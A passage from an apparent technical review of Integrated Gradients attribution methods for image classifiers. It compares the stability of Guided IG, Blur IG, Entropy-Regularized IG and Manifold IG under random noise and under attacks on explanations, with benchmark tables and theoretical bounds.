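Myana and colleagues tested 11 networks, six on ImageNet and five on pet photographs. They changed every pixel value at random by up to 0.1 and recorded the largest change in the map. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 25 of 255 brightness levels, three times the random change that Ghorbani and colleagues used. The measures don't require the prediction to stay the same, so some of the recorded change may be a correct response to a different output. Lower values are better:

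| Network | Maximum sensitivity, IG | Maximum sensitivity, Guided IG | Relative input stability, IG | Relative input stability, Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| ResNet101 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 30.3 | 88.4 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 0.23 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 23.1 | 30.2 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 0.22 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 134.2 | 21.6 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 42.1 | 49.9 |
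| **Pets** | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 16.5 | 22.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.26 | 0.13 | 11.7 | 45.4 |
| ViT-B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| DINOv2-S | 0.17 | 0.26 | 6.4 | 51.4 |

Guided IG had less noise within its maps than IG on all 11 networks and lower maximum sensitivity on 10, but its relative score was worse on nine. The last two measures differ because Guided IG's attributions changed less than IG's but were also smaller, so the changes were larger in proportion. On ResNet101, the two scores together suggest that Guided IG's maps were roughly a fifth of the size of IG's. In Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark, which rescales every map before scoring it, Guided IG was also slightly more sensitive than IG.

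IG scored 134.2 on EVA-02, more than three times its next-highest score. With only 100 images per network, a few extreme cases could produce such a score, so Guided IG's large lead on EVA-02 deserves little weight.

Blur IG also follows a curved path, but it had lower maximum sensitivity and a better relative score than IG on all 11 networks. Its path depends on the input and the amount of blur, so a small change in the input moves the path only a little. Guided IG's path depends on which gradients are smallest, and a small change can reorder them, as the jumps in the running example showed. A curved path is therefore not necessarily less stable than a straight one. Guided IG's instability seems to come from using gradients to determine the path, although Blur IG also starts from a different baseline.

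Adding SmoothGrad, with 10 noisy copies and 20 steps per copy, lowered Guided IG's maximum sensitivity on all six ImageNet networks. Its relative score improved on three networks, including a large drop from 88.4 to 28.5 on ResNet101, but got slightly worse on the other three. Twenty steps are few for a Guided IG path, so integration error may have offset some of the benefit.

### Entropy-Regularized IG

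Myana and colleagues' own method leaves the path alone and changes how each step divides its credit. They describe several methods with one formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i(g_k)\,\big(f(x_k) - f(x_{k-1})\big).$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$-th point on the path, $g_k$ is the gradient there, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. At each step, feature $i$ receives the share $w_i$ of the change in output. In IDGI, the add-on that Singhi and Kumari tested, the weights are proportional to the squared gradients. In IG they are roughly proportional to the gradients, and exactly so only if all features change by the same amount, because IG multiplies each gradient by the change in its feature.

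Entropy-Regularized IG chooses the most even weights (those with the highest entropy) for which the weighted average of the squared gradients stays above a threshold. The solution is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}.$$

The user sets $\tau$ instead of the threshold. A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the credit to the feature with the steepest slope, and a large one divides it almost equally.

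For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, the output is 2 and the formulas give:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 1 |
| Weights proportional to the gradient | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| IDGI | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG, $\tau = 0.3$ | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG, $\tau = 3$ | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG, $\tau = 30$ | 0.98 | 1.02 |

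At the usual input $(1,1)$, the slopes are equal along the whole path, so each feature gets 0.5 for any $\tau$.

These are the results for ResNet101 on ImageNet, with $\tau = 3$. Overlap compares the map with an outline of the object, and higher is better for overlap and insertion:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Overlap | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
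| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 0.69 | 30.3 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 | 0.37 | 88.4 |
| Blur IG | 0.310 | 0.430 | 0.064 | 0.18 | 12.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 | 0.14 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 0.00009 | 1.1 |

Entropy-Regularized IG is about as accurate as IDGI on insertion and deletion, and its maximum sensitivity is more than 100 times lower. Myana and colleagues report that, across the ImageNet networks, it is on average about 55 times more stable than the next-best method.

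Much of this advantage probably comes from giving every pixel a nearly equal share. For the model $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, the formula with $\tau = 3$ still gives $x_2$ 42% of the credit, so the method fails the dummy axiom. In a photograph, the gradient for a single pixel is usually far below 1, so $g_i^2/\tau$ is close to zero for most pixels and their weights are nearly equal. The small remaining differences follow the squared gradients, which keeps the ranking close to IDGI's, and insertion and deletion scores depend only on the ranking.

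This explanation can be checked against the published figures. If all 150,528 values in an image received equal shares, the attributions would change by the change in output divided by $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$. Such a map would score the reported maximum sensitivity of 0.000086 if the output changed by 0.033. The problem doesn't show in the relative score, because the equal part also makes the whole map larger. However, Myana and colleagues report that the weights concentrate where the output rises quickly, about as much as IDGI's do, so the maps are not uniform everywhere.

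Their experiment with signed weights supports the same conclusion. The signed variant keeps the size of each weight but gives it the sign of its gradient. On ResNet101, its relative score rose from 1.1 to 41.6, worse than IG's 30.3, but it remained better than IG's on the other five networks. Overlap with the object improved from 0.162 to 0.251, while insertion fell from 0.489 to 0.311. Myana and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to signs flipping when a slope passes through zero. When an equal share flips sign, it changes by twice its size, whereas an unsigned share barely changes.

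In this study, Guided IG had a worse deletion score than IG on all six ImageNet networks, but it had a better one on all six networks that Kowsar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested. The removal procedures differ, which may explain the reversal, but nobody has run both on the same attribution maps. Guided IG also did badly with a ResNet-50 on artificial pictures of birds, where the experimenters can remove one body part at a time. Its ranking of the parts scored 0.437 against the effects of removal, compared with 0.590 for IG and an expected 0.5 for a random ranking. On a vision transformer, Guided IG scored slightly higher than IG, at 0.663 against 0.650.

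### Attacks on the explanation

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* proposes Manifold IG, which tries to make the explanation harder to attack by keeping the path among realistic images. A variational autoencoder first converts the baseline and the input into latent values, $z_0$ and $z_T$. The algorithm places points $z_1, \dots, z_{T-1}$ on the straight line between them and then moves these points to minimise

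$$\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \|D(z_{i+1}) - D(z_i)\|^2,$$

where $D$ is the decoder. This makes the steps between successive decoded images small and even, so the result approximates the shortest route through the images that the decoder can produce. The search takes up to 300 rounds per path. The method then adds up the classifier's gradients along the decoded images.

If realistic inputs in the running example lie on the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, Manifold IG follows the bent path from the first section and gives attributions of $(1/3, 2/3)$. If the input then moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1.02, 0.99)$, at right angles to the curve, an autoencoder that replaces each input with the nearest realistic one still maps it to $(1,1)$, so the attributions don't change. They still sum to 1, but the output at the new input is 1.0098, so they satisfy completeness for the reconstructed input and not for the one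 the user supplied.

The attack was the one by Dombrowski and colleagues, with the IG map of a different photograph as the target. The researchers then compared each method's maps before and after the attack, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps:

| Network | IG | IG with SmoothGrad | Manifold IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, pets | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| ResNet18, pets | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
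| InceptionV1, pets | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet18, flowers | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| InceptionV1, flowers | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The differences are large and consistent, but the attack always targeted IG, so the table shows whether an image made to fool IG also fools Manifold IG. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could optimise against it directly, and the paper acknowledges that new attacks might do so. IG with SmoothGrad also follows straight lines, yet it did much better than plain IG, perhaps partly because it wasn't the target either.

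The results also don't separate the effect of the curved path from that of the autoencoder. Autoencoders tend to remove small disturbances from an image, and the researchers trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. Enhanced IG, an older method that takes a straight line through the same latent space, would have been a useful control, but it appears in the paper's example maps and not in the tables. Running ordinary IG on the reconstruction of each attacked image would have been another simple check.

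Manifold IG also did best under small changes that were not aimed at any method. On pet images, its maximum sensitivity was 0.17, compared with 0.42 for IG with SmoothGrad, 0.75 for Blur IG and 0.87 for IG. Its infidelity was also lower than IG's (1.86 compared with 7.65), so it was more stable without being less accurate by this measure. But the paper doesn't correct sensitivity for the size of the maps, and the Guided IG results show how much that can matter. The paper also criticises Guided IG, which it doesn't test, for straying towards adversarial examples.

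Myana and colleagues attacked each method by searching for input changes that made the attribution map less similar to the original while keeping the predicted class the same. They ran the search for 100 steps from each of three starting points. For IG on ResNet101, the maximum sensitivity rose from 0.69 under random noise to 2.04 under attack, and the relative score rose from 30.3 to 117.3.

IDGI looked far more stable than IG in absolute terms (0.033 against 2.04 on the same network), but by the relative score it was better on three networks and worse on three. Entropy-Regularized IG had the best scores throughout. However, a large constant component also protects a map from this particular attack, because the attack measures similarity by the angle between the original and perturbed maps, and such a component keeps that angle small even if the rest of the map changes.

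Guided IG was left out of the gradient-based attacks because its selection rule makes the attribution map change abruptly, which makes the gradients unreliable for guiding an attack. This doesn't make Guided IG robust, because an attacker could try many changes to the input without using gradients, or reuse images made to fool IG, as in the Manifold IG experiment.

### How much belongs to the model

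Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for IG on a one-layer model, $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$, that helps separate the model's contribution from the method's. An IG attribution is a distance multiplied by an average slope, and a change in the input affects both. If only the distance changes, the attributions change at most $\sup|h'|\,\|w\|$ times as fast as the input. If only the average slope changes, the limit is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sup|h''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - x'\|$. The factor of one half appears because a point halfway along the line moves half as far as the input. Doubling all the weights doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

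Myana and colleagues' theorem covers deeper networks with smooth gradients. If the output changes at most $L_f$ times as fast as the input and the gradient at most $L_g$ times as fast, then for small changes

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(x)\| \le \Big(L_f + \tfrac{1}{2}L_g\|x - x'\|\Big)\big(1 + R(\tau)\big)\,\|z - x\|.$$

For a one-layer model, the first bracket matches Bhusal and colleagues' bound. The slope $L_f$ and the curvature $L_g$ depend on the model, and the distance depends on the baseline. The term $R(\tau)$ comes from the way Entropy-Regularized IG divides credit, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$. The first bracket remains even for an equal split, where $R$ is zero, because the attributions must still change with the output. However, these bounds describe the worst case, and nobody can compute $L_f$ and $L_g$ exactly for a typical deep network.

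A one-layer model also does not show the instability that Guided IG adds. Every slope in such a model is the same number $h'$ multiplied by the feature's weight, so if the weights differ in size, Guided IG moves the features in the same order for every input. A small input change can reorder them, and so cause a jump, only if the slopes change relative to each other, as they do in $x_1x_2$.

Myana and colleagues' measurements suggest that this extra instability is real. Of the 11 networks they tested, IG was most stable on DINOv2-S, with a relative score of 6.4, but Guided IG scored 51.4 there. Guided IG never scored below 20, even on networks smooth enough for IG to score about 10. Some of the difference may be integration error, since both methods used 200 steps and Guided IG's path is longer.

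Bhusal and colleagues approached the question from the other side by keeping the method and changing the network. They trained networks in the ordinary way, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a smoothing block. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps after its first layers and adds the result back to the originals. The results for IG, averaged over 1,000 images that all three versions classified correctly, were:

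| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clothing, output-side stability (lower is better) | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Clothing, ROAD (higher is better) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, output-side stability | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAD | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
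| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, output-side stability | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| ImageNette, ROAD | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training made IG maps more stable under random noise, and smoothing improved this further, most clearly on ImageNette. Some of IG's instability therefore comes from the network. But accuracy also fell a lot, by almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette with smoothing.

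The output-side scores are harder to interpret because they divide the change in the map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is meant to keep small. The score can therefore get worse even when the map becomes steadier. For example, if adversarial training halved the change in the logits and reduced the change in the map by 37%, the score would get 27% worse, the same amount as on the clothing images. It is also unclear how far smoothing restores the score, because the paper gives two figures for CIFAR-10 with smoothing, 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. Only the second is better than the score after ordinary training.

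Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate plain gradient maps on a five-point scale. Agreement that the explanation made them trust the model's classification rose from 2.02 with ordinary training to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. On both datasets in the survey, adversarial training had worsened the output-side stability of these maps. The students saw only one map per image and model, so they could not judge stability.

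### What has been measured for each variant

The studies discussed so far cover the three variants very unevenly. "Not measured" in this table means that none of them reports a result, though other studies may:

| Kind of instability | Guided IG | Expected Gradients | Boundary IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise within a map | Less than IG on all 11 networks | Not measured | Not measured |
| Integration error | Completeness gap only | Only together with sampling error | Not measured |
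| Baseline dependence | Test scores for several baselines, but not the change in the maps | Test scores for several reference distributions, but not the change in the maps | Not measured |
| Input sensitivity, random changes | Lower than IG in absolute terms on 10 of 11 networks, higher relative to the map's size on 9 | Two to six times IG's on tabular data, not measured on images | Not measured |
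| Input sensitivity, targeted attacks | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sampling variation | No random draws, but maps differed between processors | Convergence on synthetic tables | Not measured |

Murphy and Shrestha's figure for Expected Gradients may include variation from sampling the baselines. Using the same baseline draws for both inputs would separate this variation from the effect of changing the input.

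The closest evidence for Boundary IG comes from UNI, whose path also starts close to the input and whose attributions changed less than IG's under attack. Boundary IG's short path makes the curvature term in the bound small, but the bound assumes a fixed baseline, and the search may return a different boundary point when the input changes.

Computing time may be one reason for the gap. Testing 50 changes to each of 100 images, at 200 steps per altered image, takes a million gradient computations per network. Guided IG took about 20 times as long per step as IG in Myana and colleagues' timings. Boundary IG would also need a new boundary search for each of the 5,000 altered images.
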